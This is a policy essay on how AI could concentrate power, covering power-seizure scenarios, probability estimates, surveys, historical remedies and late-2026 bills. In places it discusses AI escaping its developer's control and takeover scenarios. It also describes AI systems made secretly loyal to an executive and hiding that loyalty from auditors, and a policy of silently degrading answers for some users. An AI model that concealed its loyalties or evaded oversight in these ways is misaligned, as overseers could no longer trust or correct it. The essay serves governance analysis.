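A few people could acquire several kinds of power one after another, because each kind can help them get the next. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three processes that could reinforce one another. People could use AI to seize control of institutions, become rich enough to bypass them, or make it hard for everyone else to understand what is happening. Control of a government makes it easier to get rich and to control information. Wealth buys political influence, and a confused public is less able to stop people from seizing institutions or growing rich enough to bypass them.

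Kulveit and colleagues point out that this also weakens the obvious defences. Voters might ask the government to protect jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to change both the policy and the voters' minds.

80,000 Hours illustrates the process with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. The American government fears China and puts all the country's AI development under one council. Apex uses its lead to get three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the attempt fails. The story shows how a technical lead could become political power without a coup. It also assumes that the government would rely on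 Apex for all its advice about Apex, which officials might refuse to do.

Gaining control of several chokepoints through money alone would be slow. No company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. If one did, and its income then doubled every year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, it would take about seven years to reach half of the world's income. A government could tax the company, break it up or take it over during that time, unless the company had already used its money to prevent that.

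### When AI does the research

A lead in AI could grow faster than a fortune if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a lead of a few months matters much more when progress is fast. The table shows how far ahead a three-month lead would put a company if its rival follows exactly the same path.

| Time for AI ability to double | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
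|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

The rival still reaches every level three months later. The lead becomes lasting power only if the leader uses those months to do something the rival can't undo, such as developing a decisive weapon or taking over the supply of chips.

Whether the leader in AI pulls further ahead depends largely on whether research gets easier or harder as AI improves. If the first doubling in capability takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the last, then after about eleven months the leader will be 16 times as capable as at the start, and a rival three months behind will be less than 4 times as capable. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the gap will shrink. Shortages of chips for experiments could also slow the leader.

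There is some evidence that the feedback has begun. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes this passage and advises readers to ignore AI companies' warnings, because the companies kept releasing stronger models after calling for a slower pace. Those releases are a fair reason to doubt the companies' intentions, but they don't show that Amodei was wrong about the speed.

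Faster progress has not yet produced an obvious runaway leader. Cotra noted in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. The best open-weight model was still close behind in December. But a runaway lead would appear first in models that a company keeps for itself.

A country's lead of a few months in AI may matter less than how much computing power it has. Avi Parrack, writing for Forethought, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute.

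### What would make concentration extreme?

Stead and Hobbs define "extreme AI-driven power concentration" as a situation in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They mean something worse than a very rich company or an overbearing president.

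An actor could acquire the power by having better AI software, controlling the hardware, or combining AI with something it already has, such as a security service. A software lead could build up over years or appear suddenly if someone steals or seizes the best system. Disempowerment could be political, economic or military, or come from controlling what people know. A company that led the world in AI but sold it to everyone on fair terms would meet the first part of the definition but not the second.

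In the past, rulers have lost power because their colleagues turned on them, their subjects stopped cooperating, foreign rivals overtook them, or they died. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken all of these limits and so entrench a ruler's power, which is also called lock-in. Loyal AI systems could replace the ruler's colleagues, and automation could make the subjects' cooperation unnecessary. A self-reinforcing lead could keep rivals behind, and AI systems could go on applying a ruler's values after the ruler's death. A society might also come to depend on these systems so heavily that it could not switch them off.

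Lock-in is a matter of degree. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If AI cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, the regime would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years. No regime has yet relied on AI enough to show how large the effect would be.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists the concentration of power and the lock-in of values as separate challenges. Either could happen without the other. Khrushchev had enormous power but could not keep it, while a hundred independent governments could all adopt AI systems with the same unchangeable rules.

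### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by Stefan Torges of Forethought, estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything) arrives this century, and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

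Most of this probability comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two largest contributions come from an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and from a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Heads of government already hold office and have some control over soldiers and police, so they have fewer chokepoints left to acquire. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. Torges rates these routes as less likely mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

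The 23 per cent applies only if both assumptions hold, so its contribution to the overall risk is 23 per cent multiplied by the chance that both do. The chances in the first two columns below are invented.

| Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance that alignment is solved, if it arrives | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 30% | 3% |

These results leave out some ways a few people might take control, such as by using weaker AI or AI that obeys them only most of the time. Still, the assumption about alignment probably raises the estimate. If nobody can make superintelligent AI obey, a small group that tries to rule through it may lose control along with everyone else.

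Torges describes the ranges around his estimates as wide. He combined his gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a lot. If four steps must all happen, raising the chance of each from 50 to 60 per cent roughly doubles the overall chance, from 6 to 13 per cent. His ranking of governments above companies is more persuasive than his overall estimate because it rests on the observable fact that governments have armies and companies generally don't.

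### What expert surveys say

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks from AI and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe. They estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks.

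A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democratic norms. That is a much lower threshold than 25 people controlling the future. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even with the practical steps. If the risks were independent, this would imply at least a 71 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes in five years. The risks overlap a great deal, so the implied chance is lower, but the answers suggest that many experts were thinking of something less severe than the end of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may not treat different kinds of harm equally, and that permanent authoritarian rule might rank alongside far higher death tolls.

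In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of whom thought authoritarian control through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. The survey also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. 80,000 Hours reports that the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance that all human occupations could be automated only by 2116, although the two questions sound almost the same. Both surveys are a better guide to what worries experts than to how likely it is to happen.

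### Do governments or AI companies have the upper hand?

Torges's low figure for company leaders depends on governments staying stronger than the companies. By Emerson's principle, the side that can more easily do without the other is stronger.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal argues that governments can't do without the leading AI companies, because those companies have most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of what the models can and can't do. Cotra considers what would happen if one company's AI became vastly better than any other. The police and the army might have no defence against misuse of that AI except the AI itself, so they would depend on the company that made it. If the AI put the company's orders first, the government would no longer control its own forces. One of Cotra's readers replied that governments were more likely to take over the AI companies,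 partly or fully. That would prevent a chief executive from ruling the country, but it would give a president several chokepoints at once.

The American government's recent dealings with the companies show that each side still needs the other. In September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government got these promises without passing a law, though companies can drop them more easily than they could break a law. Still, companies that saw the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic in February may not feel entirely free to refuse.

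The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, has reportedly gone further by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to stop research on cryptography. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies had told the government they might be able to break encryption with enough computing power. He also reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

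It is unclear whether every company paused. OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings, but didn't announce a pause. The NSA then denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports rely on unnamed sources, so the details could be wrong.

If the reports are right, the government could influence research that it had no clear legal power to stop. But it knew about the danger because the companies had reported it. A company that wanted to compete with the government for power would have a strong reason to keep such a discovery secret.

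The government and AI companies can also stop checking each other by becoming partners. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and thinks it is sensible. Segal wants American policymakers to build strong relationships with the companies. Close cooperation may be the best way to handle a dangerous discovery, but if it is secret, voters and courts can't see what either side gets from it. One of Torges's two largest routes begins with a partnership between an elected leader and an AI company.

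### Is AI a normal technology?

Some critics think this discussion exaggerates how quickly AI can change who holds power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took many years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's abilities from its power to change the world, which also depends on what people let it do. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and much of people's work to consist of supervising AI.

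They also think that fear of AI could itself concentrate power. If governments restrict advanced AI to a few trusted companies, those companies become more powerful, and their failures become more dangerous.

Rapid progress in AI since 2025 doesn't refute this argument, because a model can prove theorems long before a hospital trusts it with patients. The argument is weaker where a few adopters are enough. Someone who wants to seize power doesn't have to wait for hospitals and schools to adopt AI if the army and tax office already have. The Pentagon came to rely on Claude within about two years, although it did manage to remove the model.

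*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing power by military force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. The paper is about AI systems that escape human control, but a company with no army would face some of the same difficulties. A head of government would face fewer, because soldiers already follow his orders.

Henry Farrell makes a different objection with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that it is a mistake to think large AI models are becoming intelligent agents. They compare the models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which also organise information that many people have produced. A price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but leaves out most of the detail.

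On this view, an AI model can't simply replace a ruler's officials. Training makes it good at common situations, sometimes while making it worse at rare ones, and it may give no warning when a situation is new to it. A ruler who relied on it could miss the first signs of a famine or a revolt. But AI may be better at unfamiliar problems than this objection implies. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack, found by one of its internal models, on some forms of cryptography.

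Even if AI is a social technology, as Farrell and his co-authors argue, it could still concentrate power. Bureaucracies are social technologies too, and they let kings tax and conscript people they would never meet. The comparison mainly suggests that the change would be gradual and messy, and would depend on who designs the system and what the system leaves out.

### Would rivals react in time?

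Extreme concentration of power would hurt most people who are now powerful, because very few of them could be among the winners. 80,000 Hours considers this one of the best reasons for optimism. Generals, judges, billionaires and foreign governments all have a reason to stop anyone who gets too far ahead, and most have some way to do it.

However, the rivals have to unite before the leader grows too strong. Suppose a leader has 40 units of power and three rivals have 20 each. Together the rivals have 60 and can stop the leader. If the leader doubles its power before they agree to act, it has 80 and they can no longer stop it. The rivals would also have to trust one another, and the leader could offer one of them a share in return for staying out.

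Several things could give them more time. AI research might speed up less than Cotra fears, or the speed-up might fade and let others catch up. Competition could also keep making better models available to everyone. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own earlier statements. Few voters now have the time and expertise to do this.

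Courts, elections and legislatures work much more slowly. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's work on coups, told Qureshi that these checks developed over centuries to work at human speed and may not work against someone with a vast and very fast AI workforce. A court took almost six months to rule that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. In that time, an AI whose abilities doubled every month would become about 60 times as capable.

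Rivals also have to know that someone is getting ahead. Companies already use some models they haven't released, and if VandeHei is right, the government has been deciding in secret which models to hold back. A foreign government or a competing company might learn of a decisive lead only when the leader started to use it.

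## How have chokepoints been broken or shared, and would that work for AI?

Most remedies that have worked against chokepoints were slow, and they worked on holders who couldn't stop the government from acting. Standard Oil, for example, had dominated American refining for about thirty years when the Supreme Court broke it up. If an AI company or a president could gain a decisive lead within months and keep it secret, some of these remedies would come too late.

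### Finding a substitute

Radio helped end Britain's hold on long-distance messages, but this took a quarter of a century. Guglielmo Marconi received a signal across the Atlantic in December 1901, but early long-distance stations needed enormous power and couldn't match the cables. In the 1920s his engineers found that a focused beam of short waves could cross the world cheaply. Between October 1926 and September 1927, beam stations linked Britain with Canada, Australia, South Africa and India. The stations charged less than the cable companies and soon took a large part of their traffic. Reddy adds that rival powers built their own routes once they recognised the danger of relying on a foreign hub.

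The British government wanted to keep the cables open because they were harder to intercept than radio. In 1929 it arranged a merger of the empire's cable and wireless services, and the merged company later became Cable & Wireless. Customers had gained a cheaper service, but the same company now ran both cable and wireless.

AI users can already choose open-weight models over closed ones and Google's chips over Nvidia's. But these substitutes aren't fully independent, since TSMC makes both companies' chips and the developer of an open model can decide not to release the next one. A large company could also buy the developer, much as the cable companies absorbed wireless.

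Governments could restrict open models too. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging American policymakers to avoid broad restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). The companies have commercial reasons as well as public-spirited ones. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who want to run open models.

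### Making the holder serve everyone

In the 1870s, nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen grain elevators and agreed on prices every year. Farmers across the Midwest had to send their grain through them. An Illinois law of 1871 capped storage charges and required the elevators to accept grain from anyone without discrimination. The owners argued that this took their property without due process. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the cap by seven votes to two. It noted that the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from all who passed, and held that people who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it.

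Railways were harder to regulate because they crossed state borders. Congress banned unjust discrimination between shippers in 1887 and created a commission to enforce the ban, but the Supreme Court ruled ten years later that the commission could not set rates. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate if it found, after a complaint, that the existing rate was unreasonable. It also let the commission inspect the railways' books. Pennsylvania's oil producers had no such way to check Standard Oil's rates in 1872.

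The act also required interstate oil pipelines to carry other companies' oil. Some owners responded by accepting only huge shipments. In 1922 the commission ordered one pipeline to reduce its minimum from 100,000 barrels to 10,000. The historian Albro Martin argued in 1971 that the commission later regulated railways too strictly, holding rates so low that they could not afford to invest.

An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to sell access to their models on published terms. It might prevent the kind of conduct that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). Anthropic had a policy that could silently make its product's answers worse when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. It reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was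 that Anthropic assumed it had the right to make the decision.

A regulator would find it harder to check the quality of a model's answers than a freight rate. Asking the same questions from many accounts would help, but the answers also vary by chance.

A duty to serve everyone would also be riskier for AI than it was for grain elevators in Illinois, because a customer could use AI to make a biological weapon. An AI developer therefore has to be able to refuse some customers. The law could list acceptable reasons for refusal, but someone would have to decide whether they included Anthropic's objections to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If they didn't, the duty would have strengthened the Pentagon's position.

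Rules that help customers switch suppliers are less risky. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor. A hospital that can move its records and software in a week has a better alternative to its current supplier, whatever that supplier charges.

### Breaking up the holder

On 15 May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve Standard Oil, which became 34 companies. Every shareholder received a proportional stake in each, so John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the old company, now owned about a quarter of each successor. Their shares rose, and he became richer than ever. The successors mostly kept to their old sales territories at first.

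The break-up did allow more people to make decisions. Standard's headquarters had refused to give William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana subsidiary, $1 million to develop a way of getting more petrol from crude oil. Once independent, the Indiana company paid for the work, and by 1913 it was using a process that roughly doubled the yield. Substitutes had also weakened Standard before the court acted, as new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere helped competitors reduce its share of American refining from about 90 per cent to under two-thirds.

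Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, wants to separate the companies that own AI infrastructure from those that own AI systems. Her model is the 1933 Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking. When asked on 1 December 2026, she said Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

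Her proposal addresses a conflict of interest. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which also sell their own models and so may have a reason to give those models the newest chips first. A cloud company that didn't make models wouldn't have this reason.

However, separating layers does not create competition within them. If separation left one company dominating cloud computing and another dominating models, prices could even rise, just as two toll owners along the same road charge more in total than a single owner would. Splitting the cloud company into two competitors would instead give customers a choice, like tolls on parallel roads. Separation is therefore most useful where each layer already has several competitors, as cloud computing does.

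A break-up of American companies would also leave ASML and TSMC intact. Splitting a leading developer in two could add another competitor to a race that many people already consider too fast. Separations don't always last. In November 1999, Exxon and Mobil, two of Standard Oil's successors, completed their merger, and Congress repealed much of the Glass-Steagall Act.

### Sharing out the land

In 1946, Japan's parliament passed a land reform under pressure from the American occupation. The government bought all the land owned by absentee landlords and most of what resident landlords rented out beyond about one hectare, then sold it to the tenants. It paid prices fixed before a severe inflation, so the landlords received very little. The share of Japan's farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 per cent before the reform to about 10 per cent by 1950, and landlords lost much of their power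 over village life.

Taiwan carried out a similar reform in 1953, but paid landlords partly with shares in four state companies, including a cement maker. This gave them some reason to want industry to succeed.

These governments could act because they did not depend on the landlords. Americans occupied Japan, and Taiwan's Nationalist rulers had recently arrived from mainland China and owned little land on the island. Both governments feared that poor tenants would turn to communism. The tenants already knew how to farm, so they could use the land as soon as they owned it.

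The AI counterpart would be to give the public computing capacity or a share in the companies. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Konwinski wants a "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions computing power and access to the best models, with public, philanthropic and company support. He accepts that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes a smaller budget would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

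Redistributing compute once would achieve little, because a public computing cluster would soon be a tiny part of the world's capacity unless someone kept adding chips. Land reform did not have this problem, since a rice field can still grow rice ten years later. The public would need a lasting claim on new computing capacity, or on the companies that build it.

Jayapal's wider plan, the National AI Charter Act, includes direct payments to all Americans, funded by money taken back from technology companies. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business, and the government could shut down companies that broke the terms of their charters (Swenson, 2026, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*). The plan would also put union and public-interest representatives on company boards (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal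 Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*). A board seat gives its holder some say over how a company uses its power, which a payment doesn't. But whoever granted and revoked the charters would control a chokepoint for the whole industry.

The political conditions for reform are less favourable than they were in post-war Japan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But these majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The US government also relies on AI companies much more than the occupiers of Japan relied on landlords.

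### Requiring several keys

From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles. Launching one required a key held by a British officer and another held by an American, so neither government could fire the missiles alone. The arrangement let the two governments share control without splitting up the missiles, though it did not cover the rest of America's nuclear weapons. Two officers still have to act together to launch an American land-based missile, but only the president can order them to, and he needs nobody else's consent.

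Suppose an AI system has five key holders and can carry out certain dangerous tasks only if a set number of them approve. Each has a 20 per cent chance of approving an abusive request and a 90 per cent chance of approving a legitimate one, and they decide independently.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that an abusive request passes | Chance that a legitimate request passes |
|---|---|---|
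| 1 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 6% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five keyholders to approve a request stops most abuse and blocks almost no legitimate requests. Requiring all five stops nearly all abuse but also blocks two-fifths of legitimate requests. These results depend heavily on the keyholders deciding independently. If a president appoints three of them and they always vote as he wishes, the chance that an abusive request passes under the three-key rule rises from 6 per cent to 20 per cent, which is the chance that the president himself would approve it.

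Forethought recommends several ways to divide control of AI. Armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers should share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and their security should hold even against their senior executives. Outside teams should inspect the models, the training data and the code for hidden loyalties.

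Courts, legislatures and opposition parties would also need access to systems as good as the government's. If a president's lawyers can use AI to find a dozen legal grounds for postponing an election, the opposition must be able to check all twelve before election day, which would require comparable computing power as well as the same model.

An audit is a weaker check than holding a key, because an auditor who finds a hidden loyalty in a model can warn people, but someone else has to be willing and able to stop the model. The auditor's independence depends on who pays, and on whether a developer can replace one auditor with a more lenient one.

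### Who oversees the overseer?

Concentration makes AI easier to oversee. Only a few companies make advanced chips and run large data centres, so a government has few places to look to find out who is training a powerful model. But the power to stop a dangerous developer could also be used against a political opponent, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this is a realistic possibility.

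Releasing model weights to everyone avoids creating such a gatekeeper. It also gives everyone the model's dangerous abilities, and nobody can recall the copies.

Konwinski takes those dangers seriously but thinks centralising AI in the name of safety is a mistake. It lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier and what research is acceptable, and he argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". He also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, because medicine, aviation and engineering improved when many capable people could find and correct mistakes. He points to the internet, which stayed open because particular people chose to make its basic protocols available to all.

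Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety, adds a political reason for caution. Governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. In the McCarthy era, for example, there were Soviet spies, but in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. The essay also doubts that a society can reach a decentralised future by first centralising control.

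The strongest reply is that people can correct mistakes only if they survive them and have time to act. Engineers can fix a plane's design after a crash, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. Suppose one person in ten million would use AI to attempt mass murder. Among 1,000 vetted researchers, the chance of there being even one such person is about 1 in 10,000. If 50 million people can run the model without safeguards, there will probably be about five. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the related argument that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Each release of a powerful open model reduces the time available for that work.

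This reply is persuasive against publishing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but much less so as a reason to let a few companies control everything else. The 1,000 vetted people might be less likely to attempt mass murder, but a small group with exclusive access could do other harm, such as seizing a country. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", and his commons could give vetted outsiders access to dangerous models without publishing them. Someone would still have to do the vetting, but if several institutions could each admit researchers, a scientist turned away by one could apply to another.

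### Laws, bills and lawsuits in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in America and abroad. One of those choices concerns the threshold for a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic used fewer for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so some very capable models may escape part of the law.

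The White House accord adds outside safety auditors, but it is voluntary.

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December, but it had several proposals to choose from.

| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | The regulator, whose approval each release would need |
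| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers, under revision | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| National AI Charter Act | Policy framework | The government, through a company's charter |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The other two would rely on independent organisations. SAFE would also let the government prevent AI research from becoming fully automated by limiting how fast a developer's models improve. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

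Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would make it much harder to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk of a president using AI to seize power would not obviously qualify.

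Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft bill, so they would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm its developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic has said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it will revise it.

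The draft does have the advantage of dividing power by requiring a judge's approval, which would protect a developer from an official with a grudge. SAFE gives the commerce secretary emergency powers that could stop a dangerous model much sooner, but an official could also misuse them sooner. A law could combine the two by letting the secretary halt a model for, say, 14 days and requiring a court's approval for any extension.

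The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so such a law could stop companies from publishing their most powerful models, depending on how widely it applied.

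### Can competitors agree to slow down?

A speed limit on AI development could reduce the value of a lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes, as one principle for AI legislation, that developers be made to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

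Suppose each new model doubles AI's abilities and takes 30 days to build with the previous model's help. A company three months ahead is then 8 times as capable as its rival. A required 14-day wait before building each model would reduce that to about 4 times, and a 60-day wait to 2 times. These figures assume that every company obeys the rule and makes little progress during the wait.

A limit in one country leaves the others free to continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe will probably require many years of slower progress, and that this would take an international agreement because America's lead over China is far shorter. A slowdown only in America could also help an autocracy take the lead, which Torges estimates is one of the likelier routes to extreme concentration of power.

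Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. An antitrust suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

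It is reasonable to be suspicious of an agreement among the leading AI companies, since it could turn several competing suppliers into something closer to one. However, a public limit on the speed of automated research would mostly restrain those companies, while an agreement on prices, customers or who may enter the market would protect them. Congress could allow the limit without allowing the other agreements, and could set it directly so that companies didn't have to negotiate it in private.

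### What has to come first

Inspections for hidden loyalties should start before governments and armies depend on AI. Forethought describes how a chief executive could order AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could then do the same to its successors. An auditor who started several generations later would have to find a loyalty that very capable systems had been hiding from the start.

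Legislatures also have to divide control of military AI before armies deploy it widely. They can require several suppliers and several keyholders while soldiers still do most of the work. If one person already commands enough machines to stage a coup, the legislature has no safe way to take them back.

Companies should also have to report their most capable unreleased models, so that rivals and regulators can respond in time if one company pulls ahead. This may be the easiest measure to adopt early, because it doesn't require breaking up companies or deciding which models are too dangerous. The reports would have to go to courts and legislators as well as the president. Otherwise, the president could use them to find the chokepoint and take control of it.

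Governments can wait somewhat longer before imposing duties to serve, break-ups or redistribution. Chicago's grain elevator owners, Standard Oil and Japan's landlords had all held their positions for years when governments acted against them. But none of them had an army or ran systems the government needed in order to act. These remedies remain possible for AI only while the government can replace a supplier and still enforce its laws. New chip factories take years to build, so alternative suppliers have to exist before a dispute begins.

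SAFE's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If AI keeps improving at its recent rate, the best models will by then handle tasks nearly ten times as long as they can now. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some would still hold, such as software limits that no single person can switch off. It also argues that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards while they don't know who will end up ahead. The leading AI companies are still within a few months of one another, so each has something to gain from limits on whichever pulls ahead.
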